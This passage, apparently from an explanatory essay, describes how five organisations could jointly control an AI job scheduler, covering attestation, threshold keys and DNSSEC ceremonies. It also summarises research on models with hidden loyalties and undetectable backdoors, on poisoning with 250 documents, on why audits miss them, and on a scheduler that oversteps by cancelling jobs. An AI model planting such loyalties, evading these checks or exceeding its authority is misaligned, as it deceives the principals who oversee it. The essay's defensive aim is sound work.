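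Checking an allocation is much easier than choosing one. The model has to select which of several hundred waiting jobs to run, on which machines and in what order. The gateway only has to confirm, with simple arithmetic, that no machine has two jobs at once and that each member gets its guaranteed hours.

The members can test the counting of signatures completely. Each of the five either signs or doesn't, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible patterns of signatures. A change to the code should pass in 6 of them and a restart in 16. Four kinds of decision treat all members alike, and a fifth, reducing a guaranteed share, has a separate version for each member. That makes 9 decisions to test with 32 patterns each, or 288 cases, which a computer can try in an instant.

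Those tests would miss other mistakes. Someone might send the same signature four times, or submit last year's approval again. For these the five want a formal proof, a mathematical argument that a computer checks and that covers every possible input. The statement to prove might be:

*If the gateway orders the machines to load a program with hash h, then at least four different members have signed an approval that names h, and the gateway has not acted on that approval before.*

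The proof shows only that the gateway satisfies the statement. The statement doesn't mention withdrawn approvals, for example, so a gateway that ignored a withdrawal would still satisfy it. The members have to read the statement as carefully as the code, but the statement is much shorter.

The members cannot check the model in a comparable way. Nobody wrote its weights, so there is no text to read, and nobody can define "does not favour A" precisely enough to prove it. The members will have to examine the model by other means. *Trustworthy Computing* describes the same limit for a program called the Sheriff, which a group of AI systems would launch against a member that broke the rules. The Sheriff has to outgrow its opponent, so its code may become too complex for any member of the group to understand. The essay calls this the hardest problem in its scheme and proposes giving the Sheriff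 a short, limited task in the hope of making the problem manageable.

A correct gateway can still fail if the operating system underneath it is corrupt. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann make this point in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* about any mechanism that holds an AI system to agreed rules, and they consider operating systems the easiest part of a computer to attack. They list several attempts to build on safer foundations, including seL4, a small kernel whose developers have formally proved that its code does what they specified. None was widely used when they wrote. Low adoption matters less for a gateway, because it runs a single program and doesn't need to support the software that everyone else uses.

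Since there are two gateways, the five ask engineers from B and C to write separate programs to the same specification. A mistake in one program is harmless unless the other has it too. Programmers who work separately tend to make mistakes on the same difficult points, so the benefit is smaller than it would be if their mistakes were independent.

### Signing a hash

In *Trustworthy Computing*, the gateway launches a program once every member has signed its hash. The essay's example is a program that will monitor a new member. Everyone, including the new member, reads the code before signing. The approval lasts for a fixed number of days, and shortly before it expires, the group prepares an updated version.

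The five use almost the same procedure for changes, but require four signatures instead of all five. They leave out the expiry date because, under their voting rules, a deadlock over a change should leave the old version running, and an expiring approval would shut the controller down. Their weekly messages already provide a way for the controller to lapse if too few members want it to continue.

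Because a change needs only four of the five signatures, four members could approve it even if the fifth member's build produces a different hash. The mismatch may mean that the four share a corrupt compiler, so the five agree to postpone the vote for up to two weeks while engineers look for the cause. Diffoscope, a file comparison tool, can show them where two files differ. After two weeks the four may go ahead, since otherwise one member could block any change by claiming a mismatch.

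No gateway exists yet to approve the first one, so the members approve it by hand. Each brings the hash from its own build to the locked room and uses its own laptop to check the file on the installation disk. They load the file only if all five hashes match. Requiring all five causes little trouble at this point, because A's old system can keep running in the meantime.

### Asking the machine what it runs

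After the members leave the room, attestation lets them check the gateway remotely. B sends a random number and gets back a signed report containing that number and the hash of the loaded program. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists three checks that B should then make, each of which detects a different trick.

| What B checks | What a failure would reveal | What B relies on |
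|---|---|---|
| The signature is valid under the chip maker's certificate | Someone wrote the report without a genuine chip | The chip maker, and the secrecy of the chip's key |
| The hash is the one the members approved | The machine loaded a different program | The members' reading and their five builds |
| The number is the one B has just sent | Someone replayed an old report | A number that nobody could have predicted |

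A program can also use attestation to vouch for a particular result. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, did this for guardrails, which are programs that screen what an AI agent receives and produces. Their signed report contains m, a hash of the guardrail program, and

d = Hash(x, r)

where x is the user's request and r is the response. A user who has x and r can recompute d, and can recompute m from the published code. On the cluster, x would be the list of waiting jobs and r the allocation.

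The researchers tested their system by altering the guardrail's code 10 times, the report 100 times and the response 100 times, and verification caught every change. Running inside an enclave made the agent about a third slower on average. Producing a report took a tenth of a second, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The machine cost about 18 times as much as an ordinary one but still less than 20 cents an hour, so neither the delays nor the price would be a problem for the five.

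### What a valid report leaves open

Jin and colleagues warn against advertising their system as proof of safety. A report can show that a guardrail ran, but the guardrail may work poorly. In their tests, one guardrail caught only 54% of unsafe content. A developer can also study the published code and find ways around it.

A can likewise study the gateway's rules. If they guarantee each member a number of hours but don't specify which hours, a model that favours A could give A every weekday morning and leave the nights to the others, and the gateway would allow it. B needs the rules to be open, so the five have to write them assuming that someone is looking for gaps.

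The report also covers only what the machine measured. In the guardrail system, the developer's agent loads after the measurement, so the report doesn't identify it. If the guardrail program has a flaw, the agent might run commands inside the enclave and bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only text instructions from the developer, not executable code. Their agent also used a language model on an outside company's servers, which the report didn't cover either.

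For the five, the model is the part that loads late, so the program that loads its weights first hashes the file, rejects it if the gateways haven't approved it, and includes the hash in its report. The model runs on its own server and can send the gateways only a table of proposed allocations in a fixed format, not a program.

Changes after launch are harder to detect. According to Wilde and colleagues, the measurement is a hash of the enclave's initial code and data. If an attacker finds a flaw on Tuesday and alters the program in memory, the report on Wednesday contains the same hash as the one on Monday. B could send a new random number every minute and get a valid answer each time. (Intel's TDX has four additional registers that can record later events, but they help only if the software updates them honestly.)

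The five respond by restarting the gateways every week from storage that the machines can read but not write to. This removes any change that existed only in memory, although an attacker can use the same flaw again if it still works. Members check the new reports before sending their weekly messages. If a gateway restarts with the wrong hash, they send it no messages and the controller stops.

Old versions are another risk. Suppose the members find a flaw in the third version of the gateway and approve a fourth. If the third version's hash stays on B's list, A could restart that version and pass all three checks. When the members approve a repair, they therefore also have to remove the old hash from every member's list.

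None of the checks shows which machine answered, and the cuckoo attack that Parno describes exploits this gap. The five members guard against it by accepting reports only from the processors they installed. Each gateway also creates a new key when it starts and puts a hash of the public key in its report, so that members can tell whether later messages come from the program they checked. An attacker could still open the case and extract the chip's own key, so the members also check the room's cameras and the seals on the case.

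## Checking that the model has no hidden loyalty

The server loads the model's weights only if their hash is on the approved list, so B can be fairly sure that the approved weights are running. But if A trained the model to favour A before anyone recorded the hash, the hash still matches, and the gateways, seals and cameras protect the biased model.

The evidence on finding a hidden loyalty comes mostly from experiments on models that researchers corrupted on purpose. Other work includes a theorem about what testing can't find and proposals for checking how a model was trained. The models in the experiments are smaller than frontier models, and none allocates computing time.

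### Bias, back doors and loyalties

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes three ways an attacker could make a model serve their interests. The three differ mainly in when the model misbehaves.

A model with a general bias leans the same way nearly all the time, so an examiner can find the bias by asking many questions on the same subject. Suppose the five members give A's model 1,000 test queues, each containing one identical job per member, in random order, with all five competing for one good slot. An unbiased model would give A the slot about 200 times, and chance alone would rarely move the count outside 175 to 225. If the model gave A the slot a quarter of the time, the count would be about 250.

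A back door has no effect until the model's input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. If A's model favours A only when a job's name contains a certain string of characters, all 1,000 tests can show no favouritism, because only A knows the string.

A model with a secret loyalty, in Banerjee and Aarne's strict sense, looks for chances to help its patron in all kinds of situations, without needing a trigger, and changes its behaviour to avoid detection. They consider this the most serious threat in the long run, but judge that current models lack the awareness and agency for it. They also say that an attacker might plant a back door and a loyalty in the same way, with the result depending on how capable the model is. Data that gave a weak model a crude bias could therefore give a stronger model something worse, so when the five upgrade, they shouldn't reuse the old training data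 just because the old model caused no trouble.

### How often audits succeed

Lamerton and Roger (2026) ran the most direct test in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They made versions of an open model, Qwen-2.5-Instruct, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. Each version encourages users to commit extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only if the user already shows extreme views of the right kind. Otherwise it behaves like an ordinary assistant. This falls between a back door and a full secret loyalty, since the model responds to a type of situation rather than a fixed phrase. In the right situation, the models showed the loyalty about 70% of the time. When the researchers substituted a different politician, it appeared at most once in 100 trials.

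The auditors could talk to the models but couldn't look inside them, which is called black-box auditing. They tried five methods:

- asking the model directly about its loyalties
- writing the beginning of its answer for it
- writing the beginning of a private scratchpad for it
- having it continue plain text outside the usual chat format
- letting it write both sides of a conversation.

An automated auditor called Petri also held longer conversations with each model. Lamerton and Roger repeated all these tests, each time giving the auditors more information about what to look for.

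| What the auditors knew | Detection by the five methods | Petri |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | No clear difference from ordinary models |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | No clear difference |
| The situation that brings out this loyalty | 0% | No clear difference |
| The politician, but not the situation | 0% to 17%, depending on method and model | No clear difference |
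| Both | 18% in a supplementary test | Loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations |

Each figure in the first four rows of the middle column comes from 30 answers per method and model, so 17% means five answers. The 40% to 50% is less impressive than it looks, because at the same level of knowledge the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations before anyone had tampered with it.

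Auditors who knew the situation but not the politician found nothing, while those who knew the politician found a little. This is mildly encouraging for the five members, because the obvious suspects are the members themselves. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing every combination of suspected beneficiary and suspected situation, and comparing the results. With five members, 200 situations and 20 tests of each combination, that makes 20,000 tests. This would be a huge job with a chatbot whose answers people have to read, but it is easy with a model that produces timetables, because a program can swap two members' names in a queue and check whether their slots swap too. The hard part is listing the situations, because the tests will miss a trigger that nobody thought of. They will also miss a loyalty to someone outside the group, such as a supplier.

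*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of behaviour. The researchers made 56 versions of a model with 70 billion weights, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI auditor investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right. The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations with ordinary conversation alone. Its best tool, which uses another model to write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. On the group of models hardest to audit, the average success rate was 22.2%.

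Tools that examine a model's internal activity raised the auditor's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group. On the harder groups they lowered it by almost 4 percentage points, partly because the auditor followed false leads from them. One tool, meant to make models more honest, often led them to admit to faults they didn't have. The auditor was itself a fairly small model, and a more capable one would probably do better. But it was also allowed ten guesses, which is generous. If an auditor told B that one of ten suspicions about A's model might be true, B would still have to do most of the checking.

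Asking the model about its loyalties is not a reliable check either. *Did you lie?* (2026) concludes that asking a model about its own objectives often produces too many errors for use in real audits, and that a model may not be able to report on itself accurately.

How much a clean audit should reassure B depends on how often the audit misses a bad model and how often it wrongly flags a good one. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) measured both for a related problem, in which someone has given a model extra training to make it harmful. When the auditor was set to flag 1% of harmless models, it caught 1.4% of the harmful ones by querying them, which is hardly better than flagging models at random. Reading the training data without querying the models raised this to 23.1%, and using a full set of tools raised it to 56.2%.

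Suppose B thinks there is a 10% chance that A's model favours A, and suppose these rates applied to it. After a clean result from the full audit, the chance would be

0.1 × 0.438 / (0.1 × 0.438 + 0.9 × 0.99) = 4.7%

A clean result from questions alone would leave B's estimate of the chance of a hidden loyalty at almost exactly 10%. If the full audit found a hidden loyalty, the estimate would rise to 86%, which would give B good reason to act. A clean audit would only halve the estimate, and only if A handed over the training data.

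A newer method is to retrain a copy of the suspect model instead of questioning it. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train the copy on open examples of the suspected behaviour, but allow only a small share of its adjustable numbers to change. A model that already has the behaviour picks it up more easily. The researchers made five pairs of models, with a hidden behaviour in only one model of each pair. Ten conversational techniques couldn't distinguish the two models in each pair, while the new method could. It also worked on seven AuditBench models, but the researchers didn't test it on the one loyal to Russia. They haven't yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

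The auditor has to guess the behaviour first, which isn't hard on the cluster. The five could train one copy of A's model to favour A, another to favour B, and so on. If the first copy learns much faster than the others, the model may already have a hidden loyalty to A. There could also be an innocent explanation. For example, A may submit more jobs than anyone else, so the model has seen more of them.

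### Back doors that no test can find

Better testing will not solve the whole problem. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it reverse the model's decision on any application by making a tiny change, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested.

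Write the model's decision on an application x as +1 or −1. Honest training produces a model h. Dishonest training produces a model h̃ and a secret key bk, along with a procedure that finds an altered application

x′ = Activate(x; bk), where x′ is close to x and h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The back door is undetectable if nobody without the key can tell h̃ from h with any realistic amount of computation. Whether this is possible depends on what the bank is allowed to see.

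If the bank can only submit applications and read the decisions, any model of this kind can carry an undetectable back door, provided that secure digital signatures exist. To find even one application on which the versions with and without the back door differ, the bank would in effect have to forge a signature. The five can't reject the assumption that signatures are secure, because their gateways depend on it too, and the votes would be worthless if people could forge signatures.

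If the bank can read the weights and the training data, the proof covers only two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and neural networks with a single hidden layer. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice (continuous learning with errors for the former, sparse principal component analysis for the latter). The dishonest company follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the result to networks deliberately made unreadable, under a stronger assumption.

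The theorem shows that a sufficiently careful attacker can build a back door that is undetectable, at least by questioning the model, but not that every back door is undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that planting a back door through bad training data would probably leave traces that an inspector with full access could find. Audits are therefore still worth doing, since A's engineers may not have been careful enough to hide one, but B can't treat a clean result as proof that there is no back door.

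The five could also try to disable a back door without finding it. A little extra training may not be enough, because signature-based back doors can survive it. Adding random noise to the inputs can work, but only if the five know roughly how large the attacker's changes are. On the cluster, rounding every job's requested time to the nearest hour would wipe out a signal in the last few digits, but not one in the job's name. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) offers a more general way to remove back doors, which works when the right answers nearly follow a simple rule such as a linear or polynomial formula. The paper calls its evidence preliminary.

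### Checking how the model was made

The alternative is to watch the training, starting with the data. An attacker needs to corrupt very little of it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They planted 100, 250 or 500 bad documents in each training set, meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. A hundred documents didn't work, but 250 did at every model size. For the largest models, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made large models much harder to corrupt.

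Lamerton and Roger needed roughly 60 times as many examples to instil a loyalty in a model as to instil a simple trigger phrase, so a loyalty probably leaves more for inspectors to find. They also had an AI monitor read 100 random examples from each of several training sets and rate how worrying each one was. When 12.5% of the data was bad, five of the seven top-rated examples were bad. At 6.25% it was three of five, and at 3.125% one of three. These numbers are small, but the researchers argue that a single flagged example is enough to start an investigation. Samples of 100 would have contained about 12, 6 and 3 bad examples at those rates, so the monitor gave its top rating to fewer than half of them.

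Filtering is less effective for frontier models because they train on so much text. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that if a filter removes 99.9% of the bad data, the attacker can compensate by planting 1,000 times as much. In the running example of 250 documents, that means planting 250,000, which is still only about 0.0003% of the text that a very large model might train on. They also cite an attack whose data got past a filter built to look for exactly that data. Filtering is easier for the five because their dataset is small. If the cluster's records list 2 million past jobs, an attacker who needed 250,000 false entries would have to invent an eighth of the history, and B to E could compare the entries with their own records of what they submitted.

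Inspecting the data is pointless if the trainer then uses different data. The members can check for this in three steps:

1. Before training, they inspect the data and the code and record hashes of both. They also draw the random numbers together, with the sealed envelopes they used for choosing a machine, which closes the route that Goldwasser and colleagues describe.
2. They divide the training into 1,000 segments. At the end of each, the training machine saves a checkpoint (a copy of the weights and anything else needed to continue from there) and publishes its hash.
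3. Afterwards, they choose 50 segments at random. They repeat each one from the checkpoint before it, in a data centre that all of them trust, and compare the resulting hash with the published one.

If the trainer altered m of the 1,000 segments, the chance that the members repeat at least one of them is

1 − C(1000 − m, 50) / C(1000, 50)

| Altered segments | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
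| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 50 | 93% |

To have a 95% chance of catching a trainer who altered ten segments, the members would have to repeat 258 segments. If the trainer altered only one, they would have to repeat 950, almost the whole run.

Tampering with even one segment could matter. The largest models in the experiments by Souly and colleagues trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so one segment in a thousand would hold 260 million, more than 600 times the roughly 420,000 tokens in their 250 documents. However, they spread the documents across the whole run, so it is unclear whether putting them all in one segment would work as well. In a smaller experiment, they found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a back door. The members should therefore always repeat the last few segments as well as the random ones.

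The comparison in step 3 works only if repeating a segment of training gives exactly the same weights, which it usually doesn't. Banerjee and Aarne still treated this as a research problem in 2026, calling repeatable training runs a promising direction. They also note that the weights change too often during training for there to be a fixed hash to check them against. Storage would be a bottleneck for keeping a complete record, since 1,000 checkpoints of a model with 5 trillion weights would take up 60 petabytes at 12 bytes per weight. A cryptographic proof that the trainer followed the procedure could replace the repetition, but Goldwasser and colleagues warn that producing one takes considerably more work than the training itself. Scher and Thiergart discuss repeating part of the work as a way to verify treaties between states, and expect most of the methods they survey to need years of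 development.

Even a perfect repetition of the training shows only that the trainer followed the declared recipe. If the bad documents were already in the data when the members recorded its hash, every segment will still match.

People may be easier to check than training runs. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistle-blower programmes to work well, and both have strong precedents. B could interview each engineer who worked on A's model, and the new company could promise to protect anyone who reports tampering. Junior engineers are especially worth interviewing. Banerjee and Aarne point out that executives can often override security controls, but someone more junior usually has to carry out the work.

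### Audit, retrain or confine

The five can audit A's model, train a new one together, or assume the model has a hidden loyalty and let it only give advice, which a small trusted program checks.

| Choice | Main cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Audit A's model | Expert time, and A's training records | The auditors miss a rare trigger |
| Retrain jointly from inspected data | A full training run | Inspectors miss bad data, or the records are already biased towards A |
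| Confine the model to advice | Exact rules, which somebody has to write | The model favours A within the rules |

Few groups of principals could afford to train a second frontier model, so most can only audit the existing one. The weakness of an audit is that A supplies everything the auditors look at.

Joint retraining means A's engineers no longer build the model alone. But the easiest way to train a new scheduler is to have it imitate the old one, and it would then learn any favouritism in the old one's decisions. Cleaning up those decisions first may not prevent this. Banerjee and Aarne describe research in which one model acquired a trait from another model's output, even though the output was unrelated to the trait. This happened only when both models came from the same base model. The five should therefore start from fresh weights and train on data about the jobs (how long they took,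 what they needed, when they were due), leaving out the slots A's model assigned.

A great advantage of confinement is that nobody needs to know whether the model is loyal to A. But it protects only as well as its rules do, and it suits some controllers much better than others. A program can easily check a timetable, but if the controller advised five governments on arms control, no short program could distinguish good advice from advice that quietly helped one of them.

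The five members combine retraining with confinement. A scheduling model with 100 million weights is small enough to train in a few days, and its 1,000 checkpoints take up 1.2 terabytes, which fits on one disk. The members use the identical servers left over from the batch of 20, which makes an exact match more likely. Each member repeats all 1,000 segments, so no altered segment goes unchecked. They then run the name-swapping tests on the finished model and record its hash. They also close the gap in the gateways' rules by guaranteeing each member a share of the weekday mornings.

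A model that is loyal to nobody can still exceed its authority. The cluster's scheduler, for example, might cancel everyone's long jobs to shorten the queue. Swapping the members' names would not reveal this problem, because the model treats all five members the same way. The members also test the model on queues that it could clear only by breaking a rule. In addition, the gateways reject any proposal that cancels a job without its owner's signature.

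## Creating the principals' keys and ending the operator's access

The gateways act on the members' signatures, but nobody has yet created the keys that make those signatures. The cluster still accepts only A's keys and passwords. The five have to create keys that put their voting rules into effect, and then make A's keys and passwords useless.

The evidence for the first task is good. The mathematics is decades old, and the organisation that guards the internet's most important signing key publishes detailed records of how it does this. The second task relies on ordinary security practice, one experiment from 2024 and some hardware that does not exist yet. Nobody knows how to prove that A kept no copy of the weights.

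### Splitting a secret

The gateways count signatures from separate keys. This doesn't work for an outside system that accepts only one key, or for an encrypted file, which contains no program to count them. In those cases, several members have to control a single key together.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a secret in 1979. It uses the fact that two points determine a line and one point doesn't. Suppose that the secret is 7. A dealer picks a random slope, here 3, and writes

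f(x) = 7 + 3x (modulo 11)

where "modulo 11" means dividing by 11 and keeping only the remainder. The dealer gives f(1) = 10 to the first person, f(2) = 2 to the second and f(3) = 5 to the third. Any two of them can recover the secret. The first two subtract their shares to get the slope, 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11, and then step back from x = 1 to x = 0, which gives 10 − 3 = 7. They could also multiply each share by a fixed number and add the results:

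2 × 10 − 1 × 2 = 18 = 7 (modulo 11)

The multipliers, 2 and −1, depend only on which two people take part. The person with the share 10 knows that the secret and the slope add up to 10, but every secret from 0 to 10 fits some slope, so they can't learn anything about the secret from their share alone. A 4-of-5 rule needs a cubic curve instead of a line, and real systems replace 11 with a prime number that has dozens of digits.

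The weakness here is that the dealer knows the secret from the start. If A dealt the shares, it could give everyone a valid share and keep a copy of the key, and B to E could not tell. The same problem recurs whenever the members combine their shares, because the computer that combines them then has the key.

### A key that nobody has ever held

Distributed key generation replaces the single dealer by having every member act as a dealer. For example, with three members and a 2-of-3 rule, each picks its own random line and sends every member one point on it.

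| | A receives (x = 1) | B receives (x = 2) | C receives (x = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A: 2 + 5x | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| From B: 1 + x | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| From C: 4 + 8x | 1 | 9 | 6 |
| Total, modulo 11 | 10 | 2 | 5 |

The three lines add up to 7 + 3x, so the totals are the same three shares as before. This time, nobody has chosen or calculated the 7.

A member could cheat by sending points that don't lie on one line, which would leave the others with shares that don't fit together. Each member therefore publishes its two numbers in disguise, as powers of 2 modulo 23. A's line is 2 + 5x, so A publishes 2² = 4 and 2⁵ = 9. B, who received a 1 from A at x = 2, calculates 2¹ = 2 and 4 × 9² = 324, which is also 2 modulo 23. The results match, so A's point is on A's line. (Anyone can work back from 4 to 2 with numbers this small, but nobody knows a practical way to do it at the sizes that real systems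 use.)

The members also multiply the first published numbers, 4, 2 and 16, and get 13, which is 2⁷ modulo 23. This is the public key for the secret 7, which no one has ever seen. But the last member to publish could look at the others' numbers and choose its own to steer the result. If everyone first publishes a hash of their numbers, nobody can change them afterwards.

### Signing without assembling the key

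With threshold signing the members can use the key without ever putting it together. In a common type of signature, named after Claus Schnorr, a signer whose private key is 7 picks a fresh random number k and calculates R = 2ᵏ modulo 23. A hash of R and the message gives a number e. The signature is R together with

s = k + 7e (modulo 11)

Since 7 is 2 × 10 − 1 × 2, A and B can each calculate part of this. Suppose A picks 3 and B picks 6, so that k is 9, and e comes out as 4. They find R, which is 6, by multiplying 2³ and 2⁶, so neither has to reveal its random number.

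- A sends 3 + 4 × 2 × 10 = 83, which is 6 modulo 11.
- B sends 6 − 4 × 1 × 2 = −2, which is 9 modulo 11.
- The sum is 15, so s = 4.

Anyone can check the signature with the public key, 13, by confirming that 2⁴ and R × 13ᵉ = 6 × 13⁴ are both 16 modulo 23. Neither signer has learned the other's share. A real scheme needs more protection, because a dishonest signer with several signatures in progress at once might combine them into a forgery. FROST, a well-known design that Chelsea Komlo and Ian Goldberg published in 2020, prevents this.

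A signature made with a joint key looks as if one person made it. That is convenient when the recipient is a bank or an old machine, but it hides who signed, and the five principals want to see who ordered a stop. They therefore vote with five separate keys and use a joint key only where they must use a single key.

### How the root key's guardians work

The internet's domain name system turns names into numerical addresses. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures that let computers check the answers, and the chain of signatures starts from one root key. Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) operates this key under a contract from ICANN, which coordinates the system. PTI keeps the key in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that use a key without revealing it.

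IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers" to switch on such a device. The officers come from separate organisations with no affiliation to PTI, ICANN or Verisign, a company that helps run the root zone. Two facilities hold the key, and each has its own seven. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) sets a minimum of nine people for a signing ceremony, which goes roughly like this:

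1. Security staff write a script beforehand that covers every step.
2. A ceremony administrator and an internal witness enter the room together. Neither may be there alone.
3. One safe controller opens the safe that contains the device. A different person opens a second safe, which contains the officers' deposit boxes.
4. Each officer opens a box with their own key while the administrator turns a second one, and takes out a smartcard in a sealed bag.
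5. Three officers insert their cards, one at a time.
6. The participants check that the request to sign is genuine. For example, a representative of the organisation that sent it can read out its hash over a loudspeaker phone.
7. The device signs. The officers stay until it is off again, and everything goes back into sealed bags and locked safes.

Each ceremony produces signatures for a quarter, divided into nine slots of about ten days, so the key can stay offline between ceremonies. The policy also sets the PIN on every card to 11223344. Anyone can look this up, so security depends on the cards, the boxes and the people rather than the PIN.

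The facilities keep encrypted backups of the root key. The device splits the master key for those backups into seven shares, any five of which can reconstruct it, and seven more outsiders hold one share each. The holders keep their shares in bank deposit boxes or similar places and prove once a year that they still have them. They can't recover the root key without the backups, and if every device failed, the operator couldn't recover it without five of the holders. The device acts as the dealer in Shamir's scheme, so everyone has to trust its manufacturer.

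People who weren't in the room can check much of this. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) documents the ceremony held in El Segundo, California, on 12 August 2026. The page provides the planned and annotated scripts, footage from three cameras, the logs, and the signing computer's whole operating system with its hash. It also has a certificate for the destruction of two old devices.

The outside officers have less power than the 3-of-7 rule suggests. Their cards are in the operator's safe, and if an officer's key is unavailable, the procedure allows staff to force the box open. An administrator, a witness and the two safe controllers could apparently force open three boxes, and they know the PIN. This would leave broken boxes and camera footage, so the arrangement mainly makes it hard to use the key in secret. B to E need stronger protection because the locked room is in A's building, so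 they should take their key devices home.

### The key change of October 2026

The root operators replaced the key in October 2026, as planned. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, gives the time as 14:00 UTC on 11 October and says ICANN declared the change complete four days later, while looking into reports that some systems were affected. It was the second such change, after one in 2018, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026).

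The change took about six years to arrange. A timeline from NOG.fi, a Finnish network operators' group, shows the preparations starting in 2020, when the pandemic kept the outside officers from travelling. The operators created a new key in a carefully witnessed ceremony in 2023 but abandoned it because the device it was made for had reached the end of its life. They made another in 2024. The risk of losing a key to one supplier's product schedule is one more reason for the five to buy key devices from several manufacturers.

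The operators published the new key in January 2025, 21 months before using it. Computers that update automatically trusted it only after seeing it signed with the old key for 30 days, so a thief with the old key would have needed to keep up the deception for a month. In July 2026, ICANN wrote that more than 95% of the systems that report their status had accepted the new key. At the August ceremony, judging by the labels on its logs, the operators signed four alternatives for the following quarter: one to go ahead, one to wait and two to back out.

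The operators will not revoke the old key until 11 January 2027, because they trust the people who guarded it and may need it again if something goes wrong. But the five are worried about A's old keys, so they should cancel them in the same hour that the new ones start to work.

### Ceremonies that need only one honest person

Some ceremonies give a much stronger guarantee than 3-of-7. The cryptocurrency Zcash needed a set of public numbers derived from a secret, and anyone who learned the secret could have counterfeited coins. In 2016 six people created the numbers together, so that anyone trying to learn the secret would have needed all six of their contributions. Ethereum held a ceremony for a similar purpose in 2023 and received more than 140,000 contributions.

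In a toy version, the first participant picks 3 and publishes 2³ = 8 (modulo 23). The second picks 5, raises 8 to that power, again modulo 23, and publishes 16. The secret exponent is 3 × 5, so an attacker needs both numbers. If either participant destroys their number, nobody can recover the secret, even if the other participant is dishonest.

This works because nobody needs the secret again. A signing key, by contrast, must keep working, so its holders have to keep their shares, which can be stolen. With a 4-of-5 key, an attacker needs four shares and can collect them at any time while the key is in use. If each member has a 10% chance per year of losing its share to the attacker, the chance that the attacker has four or more is 0.05% after one year. After ten years it is 43%, because by then each share has a 65% chance of having leaked. Members can prevent stolen shares from accumulating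 by regularly replacing their shares with new ones for the same key, which makes stolen old shares useless once enough members have destroyed their old ones.

### The five create their keys

Each member creates a voting key pair on its own device and brings the public key to the locked room. If A could substitute a public key of its own for C's, A would have two votes and C none, so the members read the hashes of their public keys aloud and compare them with the list on the gateways' screens. Each member then signs a random number that the others have just chosen, to show that it has the matching private key. Finally, they test the rule on a harmless change, first with three signatures, which must fail, and then with four.

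The cluster's machines must also be able to recognise the gateways, which create new keys whenever they restart. Each machine checks a gateway's attestation for itself, as the members do, before it accepts the new key. If three members could instead announce the key along with their weekly messages, three corrupt members could announce a computer of their own as a gateway and bypass the rule that changes need four signatures.

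The only joint key protects backups of the controller, which contain the weights and everyone's job records. The members create this 3-of-5 key by distributed generation and encrypt the backups to it, so the data stays unreadable if the disks are lost or stolen. To restore a backup, three members each apply their own share to the encrypted file, and only the machine doing the restoring combines the results.

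### The copy A may have kept

These measures only control what happens from now on, and A has had its model for years, so it could already have made a copy. At 4 bytes per weight, a scheduler with 100 million weights takes up 400 megabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. A model with 5 trillion weights at 2 bytes each takes up 10 terabytes, which fits on one large hard disk that somebody could carry out in a bag.

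A can prove that it has a file by answering questions about the contents, but it has no comparable way to prove that it doesn't have one. Cryptographers have come close for a single device. In 2010, Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed that a verifier fill a device's whole memory with random data and then ask for the data back. If the device can return all of it, there was no room left for anything else. The five can do this to every disk they know about, but they can't use it to rule out a copy on a disk they don't know about, such as one in an engineer's home.

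There are three partial answers, and each covers a different case.

The five have decided to train a new model inside the joint facility. A will then have a copy of a different model, which becomes more outdated as theirs improves. However, each member checked the training by repeating all of it, and so has had the complete new weights on a machine. This check gave B confidence in the model, but it may also have left every member with a copy. That hardly matters for a scheduler, which is of little use without a cluster to schedule. To prevent this with a valuable model, its owners would have to repeat the training in the locked room, on machines that they overwrite before anyone takes them out.

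They can also encrypt the weights to a joint key, so that only an approved machine can load them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) lists enclave-based protection of weights as one defence against people who extract a model. Encryption doesn't protect copies made before it was applied. The paper discusses extraction together with distillation, in which someone trains an imitation on a model's answers. Any member who can see enough of the controller's decisions could do that without access to the weights.

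The third answer helps most on the cluster. The five assume that A has a copy of the old model and make sure that the cluster won't act on its commands. The cluster's machines accept commands only from the two gateways, whose private keys were generated inside the new machines and never leave them. A can still run the old model at home and produce a good timetable, but no machine on the cluster will follow it.

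### What a copy still allows

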